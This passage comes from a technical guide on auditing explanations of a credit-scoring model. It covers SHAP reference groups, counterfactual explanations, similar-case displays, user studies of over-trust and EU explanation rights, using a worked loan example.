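| Postcode B | −0.42 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Ana's z | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The model, Ana's row and her refusal are the same in all three columns. Her postcode has the largest attribution in the first column and none in the second, where everyone in the reference group shares it. All the figures are correct, but they measure different things. The second column explains why Ana scored lower than her neighbours, which doesn't much help an auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats the neighbourhood differently.

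The auditor must ask which records make up the reference that attributions are measured against, and should request attributions against at least two groups. An applicant who saw "postcode: 0" without knowing the reference could easily conclude that her address hadn't counted against her.

### From an attribution to a test

The attribution of −0.42 suggests that Ana's address lowered her score and may be why the lender refused her the loan. The earlier paired test confirmed this, since changing her address to one outside postcode B raised z by 0.6 and the lender approved her. The rise is larger than 0.42 because 30% of the reference group also live in postcode B, so the group's average already includes part of the penalty. An attribution is therefore a poor predictor of how much an edit will change the score.

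The ranking can mislead as well. Ana would also get the loan with an average income (z = 0.1) or an average time in her job (z = 0.2), so the top-ranked feature isn't the only one that could have changed the decision. Ben's postcode receives the same −0.42 as hers, yet the lender approves him at either address. Ana's debt ratio receives 0 only because it equals the average, but cutting it from 30% to 28% would get her approved.

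Software may also split one effect between features that carry the same information. Suppose the lender replaced the postcode term with two terms of −0.3 each, one for living in postcode B and one for using the bank branch there, and the same people do both. Each feature would receive −0.21, so years in the job would move to the top of Ana's list, even though the model would treat her the same as before. An auditor should add up the attributions of related features before ranking them, then edit those features together. Ethnicity can't appear in the list because it isn't an input.

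To look for wider patterns, the auditor can collect attributions for a random sample of applicants. Averaging them all together doesn't work when the reference is the whole population, because positive and negative values cancel. In the loan model, the postcode receives −0.42 for each resident of postcode B and +0.18 for everyone else, which averages to zero. The auditor can instead average within each group or average the absolute values.

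Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, show how one explanation can lead to the next test. Their example model estimates footballers' market values using data from the game FIFA 20. It valued Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million, and a SHAP chart suggested that his age lowered the estimate. They then varied his age in the input, and the estimate changed more than threefold. A histogram showed that the great majority of players in the data were younger than he was, so the model may have estimated his value poorly, a problem the SHAP chart alone would not have suggested.

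### Seeing several explanations in turn

Baniecki and his co-authors also tested whether a sequence of explanations helps people catch a model's mistakes. They trained a classifier on the records of 390 COVID-19 patients at a Polish hospital to predict acute kidney injury, which 18% of the patients developed. They then chose 12 of these patients, deliberately including six for whom the model's prediction was wrong.

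Thirty people with some knowledge of machine learning, most of them students, judged whether the prediction for each patient was accurate, once on each of three screens. The first screen showed a chart of attributions computed by switching the features in a single order. The second added a sweep of the feature with the largest attribution, and the third added SHAP values and a sweep of another feature.

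| | First screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.2% | 65.8% |
| Answers marked "definitely" | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |

A single attribution chart helped very little, since someone who called every prediction accurate would have scored 50%. Part of the later gain came from people who stopped answering "I don't know", which never counted as correct. But the share who were right also rose among those who gave an opinion, from 60% to 69%. Participants said the first attribution chart influenced them most in 17% of cases and the first sweep in 28%.

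The study had no comparison group that answered three times without seeing new charts, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time to think. More charts didn't always improve accuracy, which fell for one patient after the second screen appeared and for another after the third. Of the 21 participants who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the mental effort of handling so many explanations.

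Studies with other audiences have been less encouraging. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey about a financial robo-adviser in which SHAP explanations neither improved users' understanding nor helped them trust the system appropriately. It also describes a study of student admissions in which interactive explanations improved lay people's comprehension. A later study on car insurance failed to replicate this result and found the opposite effect.

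### Similar past cases

A similar-case display lists the past cases closest to the one under review, usually with their recorded outcomes. If 48 of the 50 closest borrowers repaid their loans, a refusal looks odd and is worth testing. If only about half repaid, the recorded features may not be enough to predict repayment for similar applicants.

The heartbeat study in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* measured how three displays affected people's agreement with a classifier. Its 14 participants, three of whom were medical students, judged 12 heartbeats with each display, and the model had misclassified four in each set. The first display highlighted the parts of the heartbeat with the largest attributions. The second showed the 50 most similar heartbeats in the training data with their labels, and the third showed the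 same information with an input editor.

| Display | Agreement with correct predictions | Agreement with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar heartbeats and editor | 67% | 50% |

Participants who saw similar heartbeats were much less likely to accept a wrong prediction, and no less likely to accept a correct one. They often asked for more information about the patient instead of rejecting the wrong prediction outright. The editor didn't improve these figures further, but participants always used it last, so the study can't separate its effect from practice or fatigue. The study also included only four wrong predictions per display.

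Ten participants used the editor to test their own predictions. One thought the model had called a heartbeat abnormal because the beat was narrow. When they stretched it, the output moved towards normal, as they expected. Some of the medical students said they didn't know enough to choose a useful edit. Auditors of a loan model may have the same difficulty if they know little about lending, and a list of attributions could give them somewhere to start.

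Similar cases are less helpful when the training data contain few examples of a class. One type of irregular heartbeat made up 2.7% of the data, and the model classified only 70.5% of that type correctly, compared with 98.3% of all heartbeats. The neighbours it found for rare types could look quite different from the heartbeat under review. This confused participants, who didn't consider that the training data might contain too few examples. A display for tabular data should therefore show how many training examples each class has.

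Another problem is that loan records show repayment only for approved applicants. The current model refuses everyone whose row is the same as Ana's, so her closest past borrowers will differ from her in some way that got them approved, such as a slightly higher income or an address outside postcode B. If most of them repaid, that doesn't show that Ana would have. But the auditor can copy values from one of these borrowers into Ana's row, one at a time, to see which difference changes the decision.

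### Which explanations exposed unfair predictions

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The model's inputs were race, age, charge severity, number of prior convictions and whether the person had juvenile convictions. Changing the recorded race reversed the prediction for 23 people, all close to the decision boundary, and did not change it for 992 others. The researchers treated the 23 predictions as unfair.

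| Explanation | What participants saw | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The weight of each feature, as a row of plus or minus signs | Whole model |
| Demographic | The share of people with each feature value who had the predicted outcome | Whole model |
| Sensitivity | Changes to this person's features that would reverse the prediction (a form of counterfactual) | One case |
| Case-based | The share of people with identical features who had the predicted outcome, or the nearest case if there was no exact match | One case |

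The researchers recruited 160 online workers and gave each of them one kind of explanation. Each worker rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale, and two of the six depended on race. Half the workers saw a version of the model trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias.

Workers rated the predictions that depended on race as less fair, and the difference was larger with explanations of a single case than with explanations of the whole model. A list of weights shows that race matters to the model, but the reader has to work out whether race decided a particular case. A sensitivity explanation gives the result of a paired test directly. The statistical evidence for this advantage is modest. Sensitivity explanations differed significantly from influence explanations (p = 0.02) but not from demographic explanations (p = 0.07). The difference between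 case-based and influence explanations also fell short of significance.

Sensitivity explanations raised concern only among workers who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of the workers considered it fair or were neutral, and they rated the original model no less fair than the adjusted one. Because a fairness rating partly measures the rater's own standard, an auditor should record separately whether the prediction changed and whether anyone considers the change unfair.

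People's judgments of fairness also depend on what they believe caused a difference between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 participants compared models for a hypothetical medical decision. Participants preferred equal outcomes when the models performed equally well for each group, or when participants had no information about performance. When performance differed, especially in ways that matched gaps in the training data, they judged models that preserved the differences to be fairer.

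Explanations can also make an unfair model look better. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers. The model ignored grades and predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

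The researchers divided 83 participants into three groups and gave them different amounts of accurate but mostly irrelevant information. Those who saw the most, including similar past candidates, agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than the group that saw the least did. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. No participant worked out what the model used.

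The participants could not enter inputs. With an input form, they could have found that changing a Black man's recorded race reversed the prediction, while changing his grades did not. Those two edits would have given them better evidence about the model than all the accurate information on the screen.

People did better with a tool that compared groups directly. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard for a job-matching system with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The researchers built known biases into 10,000 synthetic records so they could check the answers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. But the median score on a test of how the fairness measures worked was 39.6% before participants used the dashboard and only 43.2% after. Participants could evidently find a bias without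 understanding the measures, which may be enough to choose a test but not to interpret its result.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) supports a more hopeful view. The researchers studied how people made parole decisions when shown charts of how much each feature contributed to a model's overall bias. They had no access to the commercial model behind the risk scores, so they generated the charts with random numbers. The study can therefore show how people respond to such charts, but not whether charts computed from a real model would identify the right features.

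### Checking the explanation itself

A provider can supply misleading explanations, so an auditor should test these as well as the predictions. SHAP values allow a simple check, because the reference value and the attributions must add up to the model's output. For Ana, the reference value is 0.74 and the attributions total −0.84, so the output should be −0.1. If it isn't, the explanation may come from a different version of the model. A matching total is only weak evidence that the individual attributions are right, since errors can cancel.

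An auditor with a query interface can also recompute the attributions. If the reference is one real applicant, there are only 2^5 = 32 ways to combine that person's five values with Ana's. The auditor submits all 32 rows and applies the SHAP formula to the outputs. With 20 features, the same method would take more than a million rows.

Applicants usually see only the decisions and explanations they receive. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask what an auditor could verify by pooling these decisions and explanations across applicants. They define a local explanation of a case x as a region Rₓ around the case and a simple rule gₓ that approximates the model f inside the region. For example, the lender might tell Ana it refused her because it refuses residents of postcode B with an income of 40 to 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 25% to 35%, 3 to 5 years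 in their job and no prior default. These conditions define the region, and the rule is "refuse".

In their framework, the audit has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses an error threshold γ, such as 10%.
2. The auditor receives a random sample of cases from the population.
3. The model classifies each case.
4. The explanation software gives a region and a rule for each case.
5. The auditor estimates the share of explanations whose error rate is at least γ.

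The error rate of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

L(x) = Pr[gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ].

The auditor can estimate this only if other people in the sample fall inside the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population inside a region its local mass. The locality of an explanation method, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation it gives.

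Their main theorem says how many cases are too few. Let ε be the larger of the two error margins the auditor allows in the estimate. If the auditor has no more than

c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where c₀ and c₁ are constants, then some model and explanation method exist for which the estimate has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong. When ε is small, this number grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a tenth of the size require about ten times as many cases. A second theorem gives an auditing method whose requirement also grows with 1/λ, which means that auditors can check explanations with large regions.

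Suppose one applicant in 1,000 falls inside the region described in the lender's explanation to Ana. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that region. The auditor would need to sample 100,000 applicants to get about 100 from it. Even a large collection of explanations may therefore contain almost no evidence about whether any one of them is accurate.

The regions can shrink quickly as the number of features, d, increases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For a linear rule in a ball-shaped region around a case on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1 − d) of the population. That limit is about 1 in 20,000 with 10 features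 and 1 in 1.2 billion with 20.

The spheres are an artificial example, and the main theorem concerns the worst case, so many real explanations will be easier to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that Anchors, a method that looks for the largest region where the decision stays mostly constant, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. Their results don't cover SHAP values, because these don't specify a region or a rule.

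Auditors who can enter inputs can also test the lender's explanation, an advantage that the framework doesn't account for. For example, they can enter the details of a resident of postcode B with an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 25%, 5 years in the job and no prior default. This person is inside the region, but z is 0.65 and the system approves the loan, so the rule isn't always true. But to measure how often the rule fails for real applicants, auditors need the lender to supply real rows from the region.

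Some explanations give a smallest set of feature values that logically guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are. If no applicant's debt ratio exceeds 60%, Ben's income and years in the job are such a set. Even with a 60% debt ratio, a prior default and an address in postcode B, he would have a z of 0.2 and get the loan. The auditor can verify the guarantee by entering that one worst case, because the loan model adds its terms. When features interact, the auditor may not know which combination is worst.

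*The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (Li, 2026) studies a harder version in which facts emerge one at a time. A lender might approve a loan because of a stable income and low debt, reverse the decision after discovering a recent default, and reverse it again when someone guarantees the loan. Li proves that checking whether a given set of facts is enough to keep an approval in place, whatever else is disclosed later, is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. But in simplified credit, income and medical data with 6 to 12 yes-or-no features, two to four facts were enough to secure the decision, and a computer could check every combination.

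## Using counterfactuals in an audit

After a refusal, people usually want to know what would reverse it. A counterfactual shows this with a changed version of the case, or a similar real case, that receives a different decision. A set of facts that guarantees a decision instead shows what keeps it in place. An auditor can find simple counterfactuals by hand, by repeatedly halving the range of one feature to find where the decision changes, but software can search many features at once.

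### Generating a changed case

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement with two parts. A person received score p because certain features had certain values, and would have received score p′ if those features had had other values and the rest had stayed the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible. To find such a change, software looks for the case x′ that solves

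min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original case, x′ is the changed case, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, y′ is the target score, and d measures distance. The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the original case. In practice the software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck, and the answers can serve as a set of alternatives.

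The answer depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To calculate it, the software takes each record's distance from the feature's median, then takes the median of those distances. Adding up absolute changes in this way tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to read.

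Suppose the deviation is 12 thousand for income, 6 points for the debt ratio and 2 years for time in the job. Ana could get her loan with 2.5 thousand more income (a distance of 0.21), a debt ratio 2 points lower (0.33) or 4 more months in her job (0.17). The software would suggest the 4 months because that distance is the smallest. At a lender whose applicants' incomes varied more, with a deviation of 20 thousand, the distance for income would fall to 0.13 and the software would suggest more income instead, even if both lenders used the same model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such scales reflect the spread of other people's data and not how hard a change would be for the person.

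The formula also fails for most yes-or-no features. Unless the two values are equally common, more than half the records equal the median, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. An auditor should ask what rule the software uses instead.

A poorly chosen distance measure can produce impossible counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes to those inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search assigned some students a fractional or negative race. When the researchers forced race to take a valid value, the search moved one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With the distance they recommend, the grade-point averages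 didn't change.

### Finding the nearest real case

The What-If Tool uses the closest loaded record with a different prediction as its counterfactual, which avoids inventing people who could not exist. For a numeric feature, the distance between two records is the difference in their values divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the values match and otherwise the probability that two records drawn at random would share a value. The tool adds these distances by default, but users can combine their squares instead.

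The rule for categories has odd effects. If 30% of applicants live in postcode B, a difference in postcode adds 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 to the distance. If 10% have a prior default, a difference there adds 0.82. If there are 20 equally common occupations, a difference in occupation adds only 0.05, so the nearest case could easily have a different occupation.

Suppose the standard deviation of income is 20 thousand, and two past applicants match Ana exactly, except that one earned 49 thousand and the other lived outside postcode B. The model approves both. Their distances from Ana are 0.20 and 0.58, so the tool shows only the first, and the auditor doesn't learn that a different address alone would have changed the decision.

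A real case at least describes somebody who exists. But in a small dataset, the nearest case may differ from the applicant in many ways. It is also another person's record, so a lender can't simply show it to Ana.

### The model, the person and the outcome

Neither kind of counterfactual is a causal claim about the person. In a second example, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage. The network would have given one woman a score of 0.51 if her serum insulin level had been 154.3. That doesn't mean a drug that changed her insulin level would change her risk.

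Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because such models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also note that counterfactuals can reveal errors in the data without any causal knowledge. If Ana was denied the loan because her file lists her job as starting 4 months too late, the counterfactual identifies that error.

The missing causal knowledge matters more to someone who wants to act on a counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who raises their income by changing jobs, which resets their time in the job to zero. According to the counterfactual, Ana would get the loan with a raise of 2.5 thousand. If she changed jobs and her debt ratio stayed the same, she would need a raise of 32.5 thousand, to an income of 77.5 thousand. If she waits for a raise in her current job, her time in the job grows too, and after 2 months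 a raise of 1.25 thousand is enough.

### Ana's four counterfactuals

For each single-feature change, an auditor can ask whether it is possible, whether Ana could make the change herself, and whether it is acceptable as a reason for a refusal.

| Change | Possible? | Could Ana do it? | Acceptable as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by £2,500 | Yes | Perhaps, with a raise or more hours | Usually |
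| Debt ratio down by 2 points | Yes | Yes, by cutting payments by £900 a year | Usually |
| 4 more months in the job | Yes | Only by waiting | Usually |
| Address outside postcode B | Yes | Only by moving, which may alter her debts | Doubtful if the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity |

The answers can differ. For an applicant who has already defaulted, not having defaulted is an acceptable reason but no longer possible. If the lender's form accepts only whole years, Ana's third option becomes a full year.

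A lender that wants to be helpful will probably tell Ana about her income or debts and leave out her postcode. The statement would be true, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the most important fact about her refusal. Wachter and colleagues warn that, with the distance measures they use, a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law-school example, the nearest counterfactual for each of the two black students included changing their race to white.

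Software that gives applicants advice is often built to leave out counterfactuals that require changes people can't make. That is sensible for applicants, but an auditor checking for discrimination should ask for the list of features the software may not change, then search for counterfactuals that change only those features. If changing the postcode alone reverses Ana's refusal, the lender has to justify using the postcode, even if other changes would also get her the loan.

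American credit law instead requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, according to Barocas and colleagues. The official guidance suggests finding these by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One of its two methods uses the average of all applicants. Under that method, the main reason for Ana's refusal would be her postcode, because that is where she falls furthest below the average, whereas the nearest counterfactual would change her job or her income. Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons serve to justify a decision, while counterfactuals serve to guide the next application. They also say it isn't clear that lenders use the suggested methods.

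### A capital gain that works in both directions

In the census demonstration, raising a person's capital gain from $3,411 to $20,000 changed the neural network's prediction from low income to high. But when Wexler and colleagues looked up the nearest record with a high-income prediction, its capital gain was $0, and the person was slightly younger and worked longer hours than the first.

Both results are possible because the network isn't monotonic, meaning its score doesn't always move in one direction as the feature rises. Its low scores for small gains produce both results, as an invented rule can illustrate. Suppose a person's other features add up to 0.3, any gain above zero subtracts 1.5, each thousand dollars of gain adds 0.2, and a total of zero or more means high income. The total is 0.3 with no gain, −0.52 with a gain of $3,411, and 2.8 with a gain of $20,000. The prediction is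 high at zero, low for small gains, and high again from $6,000 upwards.

Under this rule, the smallest generated change would raise the gain by $2,589, to $6,000. The nearest census record would more often have a gain of zero, because most people had no gains. An auditor who saw only one of these results would draw the wrong conclusion about the direction of the effect. The nearest record also doesn't show that the gain mattered, because age and hours differed too. Wexler and colleagues settled the question by varying the gain across a range of values, and their second model, which was linear, showed a steady rise.

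Advice based on a counterfactual can harm applicants. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant who was advised to stay longer, and who then stayed five years, would be refused for following the advice.

### What one counterfactual reveals about a linear model

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how much explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. The auditor tests whether a feature is sensitive, meaning that changing it alone can change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can change only that feature in random rows and compare the decisions for each original and its changed copy. If 1% of these pairs would get different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

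If the provider returns the nearest counterfactual with each decision, one query is enough for a linear model. The boundary of a linear model is flat, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle. Along that path, each feature changes in proportion to its weight, and a feature with a weight of zero doesn't change at all. The change in feature k is

−z × wₖ ÷ Σw²,

where wₖ is its weight and the sum runs over all the features that may change.

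For Ana, −z is 0.1. If only her income, debt ratio and years in the job may change, the squared weights add up to 0.0941. In raw units, the nearest point on the boundary is where her income is 0.043 thousand higher, her debt ratio is 0.053 points lower and her time in the job is 0.319 years longer. Each change is about 1.06 times the feature's weight, so the auditor learns the direction and relative size of all three weights. The auditor can also work out other routes to approval. For example, dividing the sum of the squared changes, 0.106, by the income change, 0.043, gives about 2.5, the raise in thousands that Ana would need if nothing else changed.

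This works only with straight-line distance, and only if the auditor knows how the features are scaled. Suppose the software first divides income by 20, the debt ratio by 10 and years by 4. The nearest point then changes them by +0.69, −0.21 and +0.21, and the auditor must divide each change by the square of its scale to recover the proportions. With the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the nearest counterfactual for Ana changes only one feature. It would be badly wrong to conclude that the model ignored the others.

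Yes-or-no features also cause problems for counterfactuals. If the software treats the postcode as an ordinary number, the nearest point places Ana 0.87 in postcode B. This is useless as advice but good evidence that the classifier gives the postcode a weight. Software that permits only valid values would hide this evidence, so a paired test is simpler for such features.

### Trees, anchors and dishonest answers

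For a decision tree, Yadav and colleagues use a different explanation, the path of questions that leads to the decision. If the feature of interest appears in the path, the auditor stops. Otherwise, the auditor changes a value on the path to reach another branch and tries again. In the worst case, this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the average numbers of queries were much lower.

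| Data and feature tested | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

A feature in the path may not affect any decision, because a tree can split on it and reach the same class on both sides. The auditor should therefore confirm the finding with a paired test. Boosted-tree models add up the outputs of many trees, so they have no single path.

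In the worst case, anchor explanations, which describe a region where the decision rarely changes, don't help at all. If Ana earns 45 thousand and the lender tells her that it refuses people like her with incomes from 30 to 45 thousand, she learns nothing about higher incomes. But typical anchors extend on all sides of the case, and on the census data they let the auditor estimate a linear model's weights more accurately with fewer than half the queries.

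All these results assume that the provider answers truthfully. If every answer comes from a different model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect it, and suggest that a trusted third party hold the real model. A provider that gives true decisions but false explanations is easier to catch. Suppose the lender claims that the smallest change that would get Ana approved is an extra 10 thousand of income. The auditor tests that increase to confirm that the decision changes, then tries smaller ones and soon finds that 2.5 thousand is enough. With many features, though, it can be very hard to prove that no closer case exists.

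Checking an explanation can take more cases than the explanation saves. By the formula Yadav and colleagues use, an auditor would need about 18,400 cases to estimate an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The 300 random pairs require far fewer cases. Yadav and colleagues recommend testing without anchors when the provider is likely to lie.

### Comparing the required change across groups

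Counterfactuals can also show whether one group needs a larger change than another to be approved. The auditor draws applicants at random from each group, finds the smallest rise in income that would get each of them approved, and compares the groups. It is better to measure the change in a single feature, in that feature's units, than to use the software's combined distance, which is hard to interpret as a burden on the applicant.

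Comparing only refused applicants can give the wrong answer. As an example, the table covers five people who live outside postcode B and five with identical finances who live in it. It shows the rise in income, in thousands, that each would need for approval.

| Sum z without the postcode term | Outside postcode B | In postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.1 | none | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | none | 10.0 |
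| 0.4 | none | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | none | none |
| Average among the refused | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Average among all five | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Among refused applicants, residents of postcode B seem closer to a loan, although the model penalises every one of them. The penalty has pushed three people just below the threshold, and their small gaps lower the average. Including approved applicants in the average, with a required rise of zero, avoids this. Resubmitting the same rows with a different postcode then shows how much of the gap comes from the address.

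The same rise in income may be a much greater burden for one person than for another. An extra £5,000 is a quarter of a £20,000 income but a twentieth of a £100,000 income, so the auditor should report percentages as well. Wachter and colleagues themselves expect large statistical comparisons to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

### How people use counterfactuals

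Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, interviewed ten people who had used online services such as credit-card approval. Eight said they would repeatedly change their details to get a better decision and to learn how the system behaved. Eight also described comparing themselves with friends who had received a different decision. People without technical training therefore already look for both kinds of counterfactual, but interviews with ten volunteers can't show how common this is.

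Hoque and Mueller then built an interface that draws the features as a network of causes and effects. When a user changes one value, the features that depend on it change too, unless the user has fixed them. In a loan version, raising Ana's income could lower her debt ratio. The researchers compared the interface with SHAP explanations in a study of 18 non-experts. With the new interface, participants made 47% fewer changes to features that had no effect on the outcome, and those changes were 36% smaller.

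This is evidence that people explored more efficiently, but it doesn't show that they would notice an unfair decision. The interface also predicts with the causal model it displays, so an auditor can't use it on a lender's existing classifier, and any mistake in the model's causal links would carry over into the advice.

The counterfactuals that Dodge and colleagues tested drew attention to unfairness, but only among people who already objected to using race. Showing similar real cases isn't enough either. In the 2026 study by Correll and colleagues, a display that included such cases increased agreement with a discriminatory model. The cases in an audit should match closely on everything except the feature being tested.

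### Objections to counterfactuals as explanations

Several further objections from Barocas and colleagues concern advice based on counterfactuals. An applicant may have good reasons to ignore it. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance won't stay in their job just to improve their credit score. A lender that wanted to respect applicants' choices by tailoring its advice would have to learn about their health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy.

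The advice can also go out of date. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.55 while Ana was negotiating her raise, she would need an income of 52.5 thousand instead of 47.5 thousand. Barocas and colleagues say that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model changes. This would protect Ana, but after a recession the lender would have to make loans that its new model classifies as bad risks. An expiry date on each promise would be a reasonable compromise.

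A more serious problem for an auditor is that the provider can choose which counterfactual to disclose. Suppose the lender offers loans at a high interest rate to applicants who score at least 0.5 and at a lower rate to those who score at least 0.6. Ana needs 2.5 thousand more in income to get the higher-rate loan and 12.6 thousand more to get the lower-rate one. If the lender mentions only the first, she may never learn that the second exists.

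One remedy is to offer several counterfactuals, or an interactive tool such as Credit Karma's credit-score simulator, so that people can use their own knowledge of what they can change. Barocas and colleagues accept that this helps but expect companies to resist, because enough answers would reveal the model. XAudit partly supports them, since a single counterfactual of the right kind reveals a linear model's boundary. However, secrecy is a weaker argument against an audit than against publication, because an auditor can agree to keep the model confidential.

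Barocas and colleagues propose that companies at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client, and studying what people actually do with the advice. Disclosing the method is the easiest of these steps and the most useful to an auditor, who can't interpret a counterfactual without knowing its distance measure, its target and which features it was not allowed to change.

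### The right to an explanation in EU law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues did not regard the "right to explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as legally binding. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage without legal force. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions about them.

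The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient, yet the information it later gave her suggested it was very good. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

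The Court also described counterfactuals without naming them, saying the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes such information as something that "could" be appropriate. The formal ruling doesn't mention such information, so companies may be able to meet their duty with counterfactuals but don't have to use them. The judgment doesn't settle how many variations a company must disclose. Telling Ana only about her income might not satisfy a court, because the Court also requires that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company used her postcode too.

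If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. An official auditor can therefore get details that the applicant may never see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from access.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear explanation when a decision significantly affects them and relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including most that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerns automated decisions, but Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output.

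It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the amendment kept the general date but postponed some obligations. The obligations for the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring moved to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, which suggests that it already applies. But it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so a lender might argue that the delay covers it too. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 before December 2027 would need to check the dates in the amended Article 113.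 The GDPR offers a more secure legal basis to an applicant whom a fully automated system has refused.

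## Why people trust single predictions too much, and what reduces it

An explanation can satisfy the law and still lead Ana to accept a wrong decision. Auditors run the same risk because they often look at one case at a time. People trust a prediction too much when they treat the score as a fact about the person, take a few right answers as proof that the model is good, or take a plausible explanation as proof that the answer is right.

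Researchers usually measure over-trust by counting how often people agree with a model's wrong predictions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, also measure under-trust, or how often people reject correct predictions. An experiment needs both figures, because a display that made people suspicious of every prediction would reduce over-trust but increase under-trust.

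### Reading a score as a fact about the person

Even if the model is well calibrated, about 1 in 21 applicants with Ben's score of 0.953 will default, although the score looks like a statement that he will repay.

A model is calibrated if, for every score s,

Pr[the applicant repays, given a score of s] = s.

About one in ten cases scored 0.9 therefore has the opposite outcome to the one predicted. Close to the threshold, nearly half do. If the lender refused 1,000 applicants with Ana's score of 0.475, it would be wrong about the 475 who would have repaid. An applicant who scored 0.05 gets the same refusal, although the lender would be wrong about only 50 in 1,000 such applicants.

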